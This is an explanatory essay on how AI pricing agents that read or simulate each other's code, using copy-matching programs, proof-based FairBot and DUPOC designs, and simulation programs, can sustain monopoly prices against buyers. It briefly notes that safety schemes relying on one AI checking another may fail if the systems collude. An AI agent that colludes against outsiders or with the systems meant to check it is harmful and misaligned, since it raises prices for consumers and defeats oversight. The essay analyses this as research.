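# Conditional cooperation between AI agents as collusion against third parties

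## How cooperation between two agents becomes collusion against a third

In conditional cooperation, one AI agent cooperates with another only if the other agent's code meets some condition, the simplest being that it will cooperate in return. Game theorists and computer scientists know this as a way out of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but each does better for itself by defecting. Conditional cooperation can also hold a cartel together. If two sellers' agents reliably cooperate to keep prices high, the sellers escape their dilemma, but their customers pay more.

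Firms already use AI to set some of their prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites two examples. Delta Airlines announced that it uses generative AI to set some of its domestic ticket prices, and in Project Vend, Anthropic let its model Claude set prices in a small, real shop.

Suppose two firms sell similar products and leave their prices to software agents. Each firm is the *principal* of its own agent, the party the agent acts for. For each side, the other firm's agent is the *counterparty*. The buyers are *third parties*, or outsiders, because neither agent acts for them, yet the two agents together set what they pay. An agent's *code* is the standing set of rules that determines how it acts, whether that is source code, a pricing formula, or a written instruction to a language model. The code is *conditional* if it makes the agent's conduct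 towards another agent depend on that agent's code. An example is "Charge 1.93 if the rival's code will charge 1.93, and otherwise charge 1.47", and two agents need little more than this to form a cartel.

### Two sellers and their buyers

The two prices in that rule come from a market model that Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) used to test learning algorithms in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Later experimenters reused its baseline values, including Keppo and colleagues, and Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. Both products have quality 2 and cost 1 per unit to supply. The outside option, buying nothing, has value 0. A differentiation parameter of 0.25 measures how different the products seem to buyers; the smaller it is, the more readily buyers switch to the cheaper one.

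Demand follows the logit formula. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the share of potential buyers who choose seller 1 is

share₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ]

where the 1 in the denominator stands for buying nothing. Seller 1's profit per potential buyer is (p₁ − 1) × share₁.

The *competitive benchmark* is the one-round Nash equilibrium, in which each seller maximises its own profit, taking the other's price as given. Setting the derivative of seller 1's profit to zero gives p₁ − 1 = 0.25 / (1 − share₁), and the same condition applies to seller 2. Both conditions are met when each seller charges about 1.47. Each then serves 47% of potential buyers and earns 0.223. The price exceeds cost even without collusion because the products differ, so a seller that charges slightly more than its rival keeps some of its customers.

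If one owner controlled both products, the most profitable price would be about 1.93, and each product would earn 0.337. (The exact figure is very close to 1.925, and Keppo and colleagues print it as 1.92.) This is the *monopoly benchmark*. At that price, 27% of potential buyers buy neither product, compared with 6% at the competitive price.

Two separate owners would both like to charge 1.93, but neither wants to be the only one charging it. A seller that charges 1.47 against a rival at 1.93 takes 78% of potential buyers and earns 0.368, while the rival keeps 13% and earns 0.118.

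| | Rival charges 1.93 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller charges 1.93** | 0.337 (rival 0.337) | 0.118 (rival 0.368) |
| **Seller charges 1.47** | 0.368 (rival 0.118) | 0.223 (rival 0.223) |

Each seller earns more by charging 1.47, whatever its rival does. If the rival charges the high price, the seller earns 0.368 instead of 0.337, and if the rival charges 1.47, it earns 0.223 instead of 0.118. So both sellers charge 1.47 and earn 0.223 each, although each would earn 0.337 if both charged the high price. This is a prisoner's dilemma, with the high price as the cooperative move. The dilemma benefits buyers because it keeps the price down.

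The sellers lack a way to bind themselves. Better information would not help, because each already knows everything in the table. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which proposed cooperation as a research field within AI, explains that a conditional commitment can solve this problem. If one player can commit to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other strictly prefers to cooperate. In the market above, suppose seller 2 runs code that charges 1.93 when seller 1's code will charge 1.93, and 1.47 otherwise. Seller 1 can no longer get 0.368 by undercutting, because seller 2 charges 1.93 only when seller 1 does. Seller 1 must now choose between 0.337 and 0.223, so it picks the high price.

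An unconditional promise would not have the same effect. If seller 2 had committed to 1.93 whatever seller 1 did, seller 1 would have undercut it to earn 0.368 instead of 0.337. Dafoe and colleagues regard unilateral conditional commitments as much harder to construct than unconditional ones, probably because the party must commit to a more complex pattern of behaviour. They also expect software to make more of these conditional commitments feasible, for instance through smart contracts and trusted hardware. The clearest case is an agent whose code the counterparty can read before acting, which game theorists study under the name of program equilibrium.

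### How an ordinary cartel holds

Human price-fixers can see what a rival charged last week, though they cannot inspect the rival's thinking. If they expect to keep competing in the same market, past prices can partly replace the code described above as a basis for cooperation.

The textbook version is a strategy called grim trigger: charge 1.93 as long as everyone has charged 1.93, and after any undercutting charge 1.47 for ever. Whether this holds depends on the discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a seller puts today on a unit of profit one round later. A seller that sticks to 1.93 earns 0.337 every round, which is worth 0.337 / (1 − δ). A seller that undercuts earns 0.368 once and 0.223 in every later round, worth 0.368 + δ × 0.223 / (1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ), sticking is at least as good when

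0.337 ≥ (1 − δ) × 0.368 + δ × 0.223

and therefore when

δ ≥ (0.368 − 0.337) / (0.368 − 0.223) ≈ 0.21.

The numerator is the extra profit a seller makes by undercutting for one round, and the denominator is the difference between its profit in that round and its profit in each round that follows. Keppo and colleagues prove the general form of this condition for two sellers with linear demand, and show that the threshold rises with the price the cartel aims for. The same is true in the logit market, where a cartel that settled for a price of 1.70 would need a discount factor of only about 0.07.

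These figures make the cartel look somewhat easier to sustain than it is, because the calculation above, like Keppo and colleagues' experiments, lets each seller choose only between the cartel price and the competitive price. A seller free to choose any price would respond to 1.93 with about 1.66 rather than 1.47, earning about 0.41, which raises the threshold for δ to about 0.39. That is still well below 0.95, the value Keppo and colleagues, following Calvano and colleagues, use in their main experiments. At 0.95, a seller that makes the best undercut gains 0.07 once and loses 0.114 in every later round, and those losses have a present value of about 2.2.

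Patience is only one requirement. The rival must also notice the undercutting. In an extension of their model, Keppo and colleagues let the rival detect a price cut with some probability ρ, which multiplies the punishment in the formula:

δ ≥ (0.368 − 0.337) / [ (0.368 − 0.337) + ρ × (0.337 − 0.223) ].

With ρ = 1 this is the old threshold of 0.21. If the rival catches only one cut in ten, it is about 0.73.

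The punisher must also be willing to carry out the punishment. A return to 1.47 meets this condition, since 1.47 is each seller's best reply to 1.47. Harsher punishments need more structure, because a price war also hurts the seller that wages it. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, use the economist Dilip Abreu's simple penal code, which specifies one path of play to follow and one punishment path for each player. A player that deviates alone, even from a punishment already under way, triggers the punishment path assigned to it. The scheme is an equilibrium if and only if, at every point on every path, no player could gain more by deviating for one round than it would lose from the punishment.

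Conditional programs that read each other's code can collude without patience or surveillance. Each program responds to undercutting in the same round, so there is no profitable first round to weigh against later losses, and the discount factor doesn't matter. Two sellers that will meet only once could hold a price of 1.93 this way, even though grim trigger would be useless to them.

### Agreements, tacit collusion and high prices that nobody defends

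Several arrangements could lead both sellers to charge 1.93. In an explicit cartel, the sellers have communicated and agreed on the price. In *tacit collusion*, they have no agreement, but each keeps its price high because it expects the other to react if it cuts its price. The arithmetic in the previous section is the same for both, but Calvano and colleagues note that antitrust policy typically targets only explicit agreements.

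In their survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that writers on collusion commonly distinguish explicit from tacit collusion by whether the parties communicate. They doubt that this distinction will hold for AI agents, which can communicate in ways very different from human speech. Conditional code is already hard to classify, because each agent shows the other exactly what it will do without sending a message.

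Prices can also be high without collusion, which for economists requires a scheme of rewards and punishments that makes the high price worth keeping. Calvano and colleagues therefore insist that prices above the competitive level do not by themselves prove collusion. They cite an earlier study by the computer scientists Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, in which learning algorithms chose quantities and raised prices by restricting output. Waltman and Kaymak called this collusion, but the algorithms restricted output even more when they were short-sighted and had no memory of past actions, which left them unable to punish anyone. Calvano and colleagues suspect that these algorithms had simply failed to learn their best strategy. They also cite work on revenue-management systems that leave competitors out of their demand estimates, underestimate how strongly buyers respond to price, and mistakenly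 charge too much.

In the market above, the rival's response to a price cut shows whether high prices are enforced. Suppose one seller lowers its price from 1.93 to 1.66 and keeps it there. If the rival soon cuts its own price, the undercutter loses its extra profit. This response is *enforcement* because it makes undercutting unprofitable. If the rival stays at 1.93, the undercutter earns about 0.41 every round instead of 0.337, and prices were high only because neither seller had tried undercutting.

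Some researchers are less concerned about this distinction. Keppo and colleagues argue that elevated prices harm consumers whatever process produced them, and Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion broadly, as any above-competitive outcome that learning algorithms reach without human design. They are right as far as the buyer who pays 1.93 today is concerned, but the distinction affects how long that price will last and what would bring it down. Calvano and colleagues expect firms to abandon algorithms that grossly fail to optimise, and a ban on retaliation would not lower a price that does not depend on retaliation.

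### When joint gain is collusion

Sivachandran and Paleja call an outcome collusion when agents sustain payoffs above the Nash level at the expense of a third party whose welfare falls below its own Nash level. In the running market, raising the price from the competitive (Nash) level of 1.47 to the monopoly level of 1.93 increases the sellers' joint profit from 0.446 to 0.675. It also reduces *consumer surplus*, what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they pay, from about 0.715 to 0.327 per potential buyer, so the monopoly price is collusive. Although buyers would be better off at 1.00 than at 1.47, charging 1.47 doesn't count as collusion because it is the benchmark for both profit and buyer welfare.

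Their formal definition also requires that a non-trivial simple penal code support the outcome. This suits their purpose of finding and removing punishment strategies in repeated games, but it is too narrow for conditional codes. It would leave out two agents that read each other's code, charge 1.93 once and never meet again, even though the agents' buyers are just as badly off in that round as the victims of a long-lived cartel. It seems better to define *collusion against a third party* by the welfare test alone, as a joint gain above the competitive benchmark that leaves outsiders below it, and to treat enforcement as a separate question. High prices that no punishment supports would then also count as collusion for as long as they last.

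Other definitions would classify the cases differently. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) defines collusion as a coordinated deviation from prescribed rules or norms, for advantage at the expense of others. Under that definition, whether agents are colluding depends on which rules exist, and Hammond and colleagues warn that existing law may not yet reach some forms of AI collusion. An older definition, which *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) reviews, requires a secret agreement, an intention to work together and a victim. Two agents with openly published codes would not meet the secrecy requirement, and a simple pricing algorithm has no obvious intentions. The same paper argues that only the harm agents actually do, as defined by an external party, should count, whether or not the agents are rational or have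 coherent goals. The welfare test is similar but fixes the measure of harm in advance. Somebody therefore has to specify the outsiders' welfare and work out the competitive outcome, which is easy for two sellers with a known demand formula and much harder for most real interactions.

Researchers who want AI systems to cooperate have known about this problem from the start. Dafoe and colleagues list exclusion and collusion first among the potential downsides of their own programme. Their examples include bidders who rig an auction, criminals whose online reputation systems let them trust one another, and students who share answers in an exam. Hammond and colleagues make collusion one of three basic failures of multi-agent systems, along with miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate. A conditional code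 combines two of the remedies they suggest for conflict, credible commitment and mutual transparency between AI agents. Collusion can also harm people who are not buyers. Several proposals for making AI safe rely on one system checking or opposing another, and Hammond and colleagues point out that these may fail if the systems learn to collude.

Dafoe and colleagues nonetheless hypothesize that large and broadly distributed increases in cooperative competence tend to do more good than harm. They argue partly that the first-order effect of cooperation is by definition a gain to those who cooperate, and that harm to the excluded arises only at second order. In the running market example, the second-order effect is larger, since the sellers together gain 0.23 and the buyers lose 0.39. A gain to the cooperators is therefore not enough to presume a gain overall. The example does not refute the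 hypothesis, which concerns broadly distributed competence, because only the sellers in this market have capable agents.

Cooperation between the same two sellers could also help their customers. Suppose each seller holds delivery data that would cut the other's unit cost from 1 to 0.9. The sellers decide whether to share their data, then compete on price as before. If only one shares, its profit falls from 0.223 to 0.197 and the other's rises to 0.261. If both share, each earns 0.231. This is also a prisoner's dilemma, and a conditional code solves it in the same way, by sharing the data if the rival's code will share. But the lower costs bring the competitive price down from 1.47 to 1.38, so buyers gain along with the sellers. An observer who knew only that each agent cooperates when its counterparty does could not tell this pair from the cartel.

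## Two sellers whose programs read each other

When both sellers in the running market use the code "charge 1.93 if the rival's code will charge 1.93, and otherwise charge 1.47", the code doesn't determine which price they charge. They follow it if both charge 1.93, but also if both charge 1.47. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) studies rules that make one player's action depend on another's. When several outcomes fit the rules and one is at least as good as the rest for every player, the paper adopts the convention that the players get that outcome, which here is both charging 1.93. Real sellers have no referee to apply this convention, but their programs can resolve the circularity another way if they can read each other.

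### Submitting a program instead of a price

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, started from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Simple software agents were already bidding on eBay for their users, and he asked what would change if such agents could read one another's code. For two sellers, his game works as follows.

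1. Each seller submits a program, without knowing what the other will submit.
2. Each program receives the text of the other program.
3. Each program outputs a price.
4. Both prices take effect at once, buyers buy, and the game is over.

The two programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither seller can earn more by replacing only its own. Every program has to stop and name a price, which Tennenholtz ensures by using a programming language without loops.

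His program for the prisoner's dilemma is a *copy-matching code*. Written for the running market, it is:

```
if rival_program == this_program:
    charge 1.93
else:
    charge 1.47
```

Each program compares the two texts letter by letter. Neither has to work out what the other will do, so there is no circularity to resolve. The idea was not entirely new in 2004. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) credits two papers from the 1980s with the same program.

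Suppose seller 2 submits this program. Seller 1 can submit anything it likes, with these results:

| Seller 1 submits | Seller 1 charges | Seller 2 charges | Seller 1 earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same program | 1.93 | 1.93 | 0.337 |
| "Always charge 1.47" | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.223 |
| "Always charge 1.66" | 1.66 | 1.47 | 0.194 |
| "Always charge 1.93" | 1.93 | 1.47 | 0.118 |

The table covers only three deviations, but no other program does better. If seller 1 uses any program with a different text, seller 2 charges 1.47. Seller 1's best reply is also 1.47, which earns 0.223, so any deviation, randomised or not, lowers its profit by at least 0.114. Seller 1 could earn 0.368 or 0.41 only if seller 2 charged 1.93, and seller 2 charges 1.93 only when seller 1 uses an identical program, which doesn't undercut.

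All of this happens in a single round, so the sellers need neither patience nor a future together.

### Which outcomes programs can hold in place

Tennenholtz's second result is a *folk theorem*, meaning that it describes all the payoffs an equilibrium can deliver. The best-known folk theorems concern repeated games, but this one covers every game with finitely many strategies that is played once. The payoffs of program equilibria in such a game are exactly those that are feasible and individually rational.

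A set of payoffs is *feasible* if the players can produce it, possibly by randomising independently. Both sellers would like to earn 0.368, but no pair of prices pays that to both, so no pair of programs can either.

A set of payoffs is *individually rational* if each player receives at least the amount it could secure with everybody else trying to hold it down. For seller 1 this floor is

v₁ = min over p₂ of [ max over p₁ of profit₁(p₁, p₂) ]

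where seller 2 picks the most damaging price and seller 1 makes the best of it. If the only prices are 1.47 and 1.93, the most damaging price is 1.47, and the floor is 0.223. The condition rules out lopsided deals. One seller at 1.47 and the other at 1.93 would earn 0.368 and 0.118, which is feasible, but the seller with 0.118 would walk away and charge 1.47 too.

The proof generalises the copy-matching code. The program contains each player's part in the agreed outcome and, for every player, the actions the others would take to hold that player to its floor. It compares every other player's text with its own. If all match, it plays its part. If player i's text differs, it plays its share of the punishment for player i. A player who deviates alone therefore gets at most its floor, which is no more than the agreed outcome gives it.

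The threatened punishment can be much harsher than anything an ordinary cartel would carry out. Suppose the sellers may also choose other prices, and seller 2 uses its program to threaten a price of 1.00, which only covers its cost. Seller 1's best reply would be to charge about 1.32, earning only 0.07. In a repeated market, seller 2 would be tempted to call off such a costly price war. It can't do so once it has submitted its program, and if the threat works, it never has to charge 1.00 and the threat costs it nothing.

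With a floor that low, the theorem also covers many other prices. The threat of 1.00 could lock both sellers into 1.93, but it could also lock them into 1.20, where each would earn 0.098 and buyers would pay much less than under competition.

### Why the buyers drop out

Feasibility and individual rationality are conditions on the payoffs of the players, who are the ones submitting programs. Buyers submit none, so the conditions guarantee them no minimum payoff, and there are no buyer deviations to check. When the price rises from 1.47 to 1.93, consumer surplus falls from 0.715 to 0.327 per potential buyer, but neither condition takes this loss into account.

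The theorem holds whether outsiders gain or lose. In Tennenholtz's example, two programmers decide whether to open private resources, such as disk space, to public use. If a third person also benefited from the disk space, neither the copy-matching code nor the proof would change.

Suppose the buyers could also submit a program, and treat them first as a single player, such as a purchasing association that buys for everyone. In the market with two prices, the worst the sellers can do to the association is charge 1.93, so its floor is 0.327, the same as its payoff under the cartel. If the sellers could charge more, the floor would fall towards zero, the value of buying nothing. In both cases the monopoly price gives the association at least its floor, so that price still passes the test.

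The association does gain a way to punish the sellers. It could submit a program that buys only if both sellers' programs are "always charge 1.47", and otherwise buys nothing. A seller that joins a cartel then sells nothing, so "always charge 1.47" is its best choice. This is a program equilibrium, and because a boycott can reduce the profit each seller can guarantee itself to zero, there are other equilibria with prices close to cost. But the cartel remains an equilibrium too, so letting the association submit a program doesn't guarantee a lower price. If the sellers' programs compare only each other's texts and ignore the association's, a boycott would not lower the price, and the association does best to buy at 1.93.

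Separate buyers are in a weaker position because one household's refusal costs the sellers almost nothing. To gain leverage, they would have to form a cartel in which each buyer refuses only if the others do, using something like the sellers' own copy-matching code.

### Doing without identical code

Exact matching fails easily. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a copy that differs by an irrelevant detail, perhaps a comment. In the example market, each program would detect the difference, both would charge 1.47, and the buyers would keep their surplus. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of programs that rely on exact matching to a war between incompatible cliques.

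Brittleness gives buyers some protection, although researchers in this field treat it as a defect to repair, and for most uses of cooperation it is one. If two sellers need exactly the same file, down to the last character, one must send it to the other or both must get it from a common supplier. That contact is a practical hurdle to collusion and possible evidence of it. A program that cooperates with differently written programs lowers the hurdle.

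One remedy is for the programs to look for a proof instead of comparing texts. Barasz and colleagues' FairBot cooperates if it can prove, in a standard formal system for arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. A seller's version charges 1.93 if it finds a proof that the rival's program will charge 1.93, and 1.47 if it doesn't. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, the rival can't undercut this program while it charges 1.93.

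It is much less obvious what happens when two of these programs face each other. Each looks for a proof about the other, whose price depends on a proof about the first, so the search seems endless. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report asking about a hundred computer science graduate students and faculty what the programs would do. Around 95% guessed that the search would fail and the programs would defect. They actually cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself.

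To apply the argument to the two sellers, let A be the statement that seller 1's program charges 1.93, and let B be the same statement about seller 2's program.

- If A is provable, seller 2's program will find the proof and charge 1.93, so B is true. If B is provable, A is true for the same reason.
- Suppose "A and B" is provable. Then A is provable and B is provable, so both are true.
- A proof of "A and B" would therefore make "A and B" true, and the formal system can establish this much from the two program texts.
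- By Löb's theorem, the system proves "A and B". Each program finds its proof and charges 1.93.

Barasz and colleagues assume that programs can search through all proofs. Critch and colleagues show that the result still holds when the search stops at a fixed proof length, provided the limit is large enough. They call the program with this limit DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

Critch and colleagues also examine DUPOC's mirror image, CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, even though the design seems friendlier, because Löb's theorem lets them prove that both will defect. In the running market, two sellers using CUPOD therefore end up at a price of 1.47. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows, for a particular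 proof system, that when DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. The seller using CUPOD would then earn 0.118 and the seller using DUPOC 0.368.

Proof-based programs make a cartel easier to join in one respect. Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and in many cases even if they use different formal systems. Two firms' engineers could therefore write compatible programs without exchanging a file. They would still have to aim at compatible prices, though. If one program requires proof of exactly 1.93 and the other requires proof of exactly 1.90, neither finds a proof and both charge 1.47. Programs that accept any price above some minimum would be compatible more often. This problem does not arise in the prisoner's dilemma, which has only one cooperative action. For a game with three actions, Critch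 and colleagues left open the problem of building a proof-based program that aims for the best joint outcome and falls back on the second best.

The other obstacle is readability. A DUPOC program cooperates only if it can verify that the other program will too, so a seller with tangled pricing software faces a rival price of 1.47 even if its own software would have charged 1.93. That gives sellers a reason to write pricing code that a rival can understand. The search for a proof also takes a lot of computation. Critch and colleagues note that a program could save nearly all of the time by trying the expected proof first, but Duclaux and colleagues still describe the full search as computationally impractical, and they derive their outcomes by proving how the programs behave rather than by running them.

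PrudentBot, a stricter design by Barasz and colleagues, also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. This lets it exploit unconditional cooperators. Against a seller that always charges 1.93, FairBot charges 1.93 and earns 0.337, while PrudentBot charges 1.47 and earns 0.368. PrudentBot's cartel is harder to join, since a seller must be prepared to punish undercutting as well as refrain from it. The design also shows that a program's behavior can depend on how its counterparty would treat someone else. Here that is a hypothetical undercutter, and the code still takes no account of the buyers.

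### Running the rival's program

A program can also find out what its rival will do by running it. The trouble is that the rival's program may run the first program in turn, and so on without end. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a small amount of randomness. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the opponent's program against itself and does whatever the opponent does. For a seller this would be:

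```
with probability ε:
    charge 1.93
otherwise:
    run rival_program against this_program
    charge whatever price it charges
```

When two such programs meet, each level of simulation has a chance ε of stopping. With ε at 0.05, the chain is 19 simulations long on average. The program at the bottom charges 1.93, and each program above it copies that price, all the way up to the real market.

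Now suppose seller 1 submits "always charge 1.47" instead. Seller 2's program charges 1.93 with probability ε and otherwise copies the low price, so undercutting does not pay if

0.337 ≥ ε × 0.368 + (1 − ε) × 0.223

which holds for any ε up to about 0.79. This is the grim-trigger condition from the ordinary cartel, with 1 − ε in the place of the discount factor. Oesterheld himself likens the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The simulations amount to an imagined history of repeated play. In an ordinary cartel, however, the discount factor depends on how patient the sellers are, whereas here the programmer simply chooses ε. The cost of a small ε is computing time. The cost of a larger one is generosity towards undercutters, though with ε at 0.05 a seller facing a permanent undercutter would earn 0.218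 instead of 0.223.

This design probably requires less of a prospective cartel member than any of the others. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that a large neural network is straightforward to run, even though proving anything about it may be impossible. A seller's pricing software could therefore be entirely opaque and still qualify, as long as it charges 1.93 when simulated.

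*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that different designs can also cooperate with one another: the simulating program, a slightly relaxed PrudentBot, DUPOC and a close relative of DUPOC. Each pair is an equilibrium. The copy-matching code cooperates with none of them. Oesterheld calls the results reassuring, and they are for designers of cooperative agents, but they also mean that two sellers could independently choose quite different methods of securing cooperation and still end up charging buyers the monopoly price.

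Simulation is harder in larger groups. If a program has to simulate two others, each of which simulates two more, the number of simulations can multiply without limit. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by having each program first draw a random number of imagined earlier rounds. The program then runs all the programs, including itself, on versions of the random input that place them in earlier rounds, so the simulations can never nest deeper than the number drawn. If all the programs have access to the same random numbers, they can sustain any feasible payoffs that leave every player strictly above its floor, which restores essentially the whole folk theorem.

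Without shared random numbers, simulation-based programs cannot always sustain full cooperation. The full version of *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) gives an example in which three pirates share 30 pieces of gold. They get 10 each if all cooperate, but a lone defector can take 14. Stopping a defector takes two lawyers, so the other two pirates must each hire one. If their programs randomise separately, they often don't both detect the defection. The paper proves that no simulation-based programs of the kind it studies can sustain full cooperation in this game without shared random numbers.

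That limit protects buyers less than it might seem. In a price cartel of three, either rival can punish an undercutter alone by cutting its own price, so the two don't need to act together. Cooper and colleagues also recover a folk theorem without shared randomness for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the players' actions. For two sellers in a prisoner's dilemma, Oesterheld's simpler program is enough to sustain cooperation.

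### Code in place of a contract

A much older way for sellers to commit themselves is to sign a contract. Suppose the two sellers agreed in writing to charge 1.93, and that either would pay the other damages for undercutting. In the market with two prices, undercutting gains a seller 0.031, so damages slightly above that would hold the cartel together.

Competition law prevents the sellers from binding each other with an enforceable contract. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, quoted in *Algorithmic collusion* (Dorner, 2021), declares every contract "in restraint of trade or commerce" illegal. Courts do not award damages for breach of an illegal agreement, and a seller that sued for them would be confessing to the cartel. The sellers are therefore left to monitor and punish each other, as in an ordinary cartel.

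Programs that read each other replace the enforceable contract that the sellers lack. When the sellers submit the copy-matching code, undercutting costs 0.114, several times the damages needed to deter it. A ban on enforcing cartel contracts normally protects buyers by leaving sellers in the prisoner's dilemma, but it has no effect here because the sellers don't need a court.

The argument also applies to institutions. Critch and colleagues imagine two institutions that each adopt a policy of cooperating once they know the other will, inspect each other's rules and staff, and sign a "cooperative affidavit" recording what they found. Critch and colleagues stress that the affidavit is not a contract and adds no enforcement. The facts it records about each side's policies are enough to start the cooperation. If the policies concerned prices, the affidavit would contain no promise for a court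 to refuse to enforce. Pricing is a plausible application, since Critch and colleagues report that an earlier paper by Adam Kalai and three co-authors developed its theory of conditional commitments with price competition among its uses.

Something must still do one part of the court's job, which is to make sure that the program a seller shows is the one that sets its price. In Tennenholtz's game, a shared computer ensures this because it reads and runs both programs. If the two firms use their own servers, seller 1 could show seller 2 the copy-matching code and secretly run "always charge 1.47".

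Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has *undetectable deviations* if it can always swap its program for another that looks the same to its opponent but takes a different action. They prove that if both players can do this, the only outcomes of program equilibria (without randomising over programs) are the equilibria of the original game. In the running market, that means a price of 1.47. Testing a rival's program cannot fully replace reading it, because the program can cooperate on the test inputs and undercut on others. The cartel therefore depends on how well the sellers can verify each other's code, and buyers benefit when verification is poor.

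Sellers' programs may have only partial information about each other. In simulations with eight programs playing a prisoner's dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues varied how much each program could learn about its opponent's identity. Except in narrow ranges at low transparency, greater transparency raised both the highest level of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the level that emerged when successful programs spread. In this setting, openness between sellers made collusion possible.

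### Competition is an equilibrium too

The folk theorem doesn't imply that sellers with readable programs will collude. If both sellers submit "always charge 1.47", neither can gain by submitting something else, since 1.47 is the best reply to 1.47. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that every equilibrium of the original game in which players do not randomise remains a program equilibrium. The folk theorem covers the monopoly price, the competitive price and 1.20, which would be even better for buyers, and it gives no reason to expect one over another. In larger groups it can rule out almost nothing. Bastianello and Ismail show that with four or more players, if everybody gets the worst possible payoff when the conditional strategies fail to settle on an outcome, each combination of actions has an equilibrium that supports it.

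The objection is correct about the theorem, but the two equilibria are not equally secure. Suppose both sellers run "always charge 1.47" and seller 1 switches to the copy-matching code. The programs' texts differ, so both sellers still charge 1.47 and seller 1 still earns 0.223. If seller 2 later adopts the same code, both earn 0.337. If one seller then switched back alone, it would lose 0.114. Conditional code therefore lets a seller offer to collude without the risk it would take in an ordinary market, where a seller that tries to start a cartel by raising its price first earns 0.118 instead of 0.223 until its rival follows.

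Duclaux and colleagues provide some evidence on which equilibrium might emerge. With their eight programs and full transparency, they found three groups of equilibria: one in which both players are certain to cooperate, one in which both are certain to defect, and one in which both cooperate with probability 11/18. They then simulated a population in which programs meet at random and those with above-average payoffs become more common. From every starting mix they drew, the population ended in full cooperation. When they repeated the simulation with three other collections of programs, 100% of starting mixes ended in full cooperation for two collections and 97.5% did for the third.

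This result is suggestive, but it doesn't predict what sellers would do. The simulation included only hand-picked programs, most of which respond in some way to the opponent's code. It also modeled a large population of programs meeting at random, whereas the market has two firms choosing their software. The payoffs differ too. Compared with mutual defection, a player in the simulated game loses half as much by cooperating with a defector as it gains from mutual cooperation. In the market example, it loses about 0.9 times as much as it gains. Cooperating with a rival that undercuts is therefore more harmful in the market, although the temptation to undercut is also smaller.

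The safest reading is that readable code removes the obstacle that keeps two willing sellers from colluding. Whether they are willing, and whether they settle on the same price, depends on how firms choose their programs. Economists who model competition between pricing algorithms try to explain that choice, which the folk theorem takes as given.

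## Pricing algorithms that a rival can work out

Few firms would show a competitor their pricing code, but an online shop's prices are public. A rival can work out the shop's pricing rule by changing its own price and watching the response. *Pricing with algorithms* (Lamba and Zhuk, 2022) studies two sellers who do this. Under the paper's assumptions, the competitive price is not an equilibrium. This is a stronger result than the folk theorem for programs that read each other, in which the competitive price is one equilibrium among many.

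### Fast rules that change slowly

Each seller in the model chooses a rule that turns the rival's current price into its own price. The market then runs as follows.

1. The two rules respond to each other at short intervals until prices settle.
2. Customers arrive at random and buy at the prices then in force.
3. At random moments, one seller gets a chance to replace its rule. It may first set a few prices by hand, to see how the rival's rule responds and to choose the price from which its new rule will start.

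Probing takes little time because the rules react quickly. A seller needs to try each possible price at most once. If the rules react once an hour and each seller revises its rule five times a year, probing a rule with two possible prices takes two hours out of roughly ten weeks. With a hundred possible prices, it takes about four days.

Between revisions, a rule is a commitment. A seller that has worked out its rival's rule can count on that rule to stay in force for some time, whereas in an ordinary repeated market both sellers decide afresh every round. The weight a seller gives to what happens after the next revision is

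β = μ / (r + μ)

where μ is the number of revision chances per year and r is the yearly interest rate. With five chances a year and 5% interest, β is about 0.99.

### How "always 1.47" unravels

If the only prices are 1.47 and 1.93, there are four possible rules:

| Rule | Price when the rival charges 1.47 | Price when the rival charges 1.93 |
|---|---|---|
| Always competitive | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| Always monopoly | 1.93 | 1.93 |
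| Match | 1.47 | 1.93 |
| Reverse | 1.93 | 1.47 |

Lamba and Zhuk look for *Markov perfect equilibria*, in which a seller revising its rule considers only its rival's current rule and picks the most profitable reply, knowing that both sellers will keep choosing this way.

Suppose seller 1 runs "always competitive" and seller 2 gets a chance to revise.

1. Seller 2 could also run "always competitive", but "match" costs it nothing. As with the copy-matching code, both prices stay at 1.47 for now.
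2. When seller 1's turn comes, it probes and finds that seller 2 will charge whatever it charges, so it opens at 1.93 and adopts "match" too.
3. Neither seller has a reason to leave, since a cut to 1.47 would bring the rival down almost at once.

Seller 2 can foresee all this at the first step. With β at 0.99, "match" is worth 0.336 per potential buyer, averaged over time, compared with 0.223 if both sellers always charge the competitive price.

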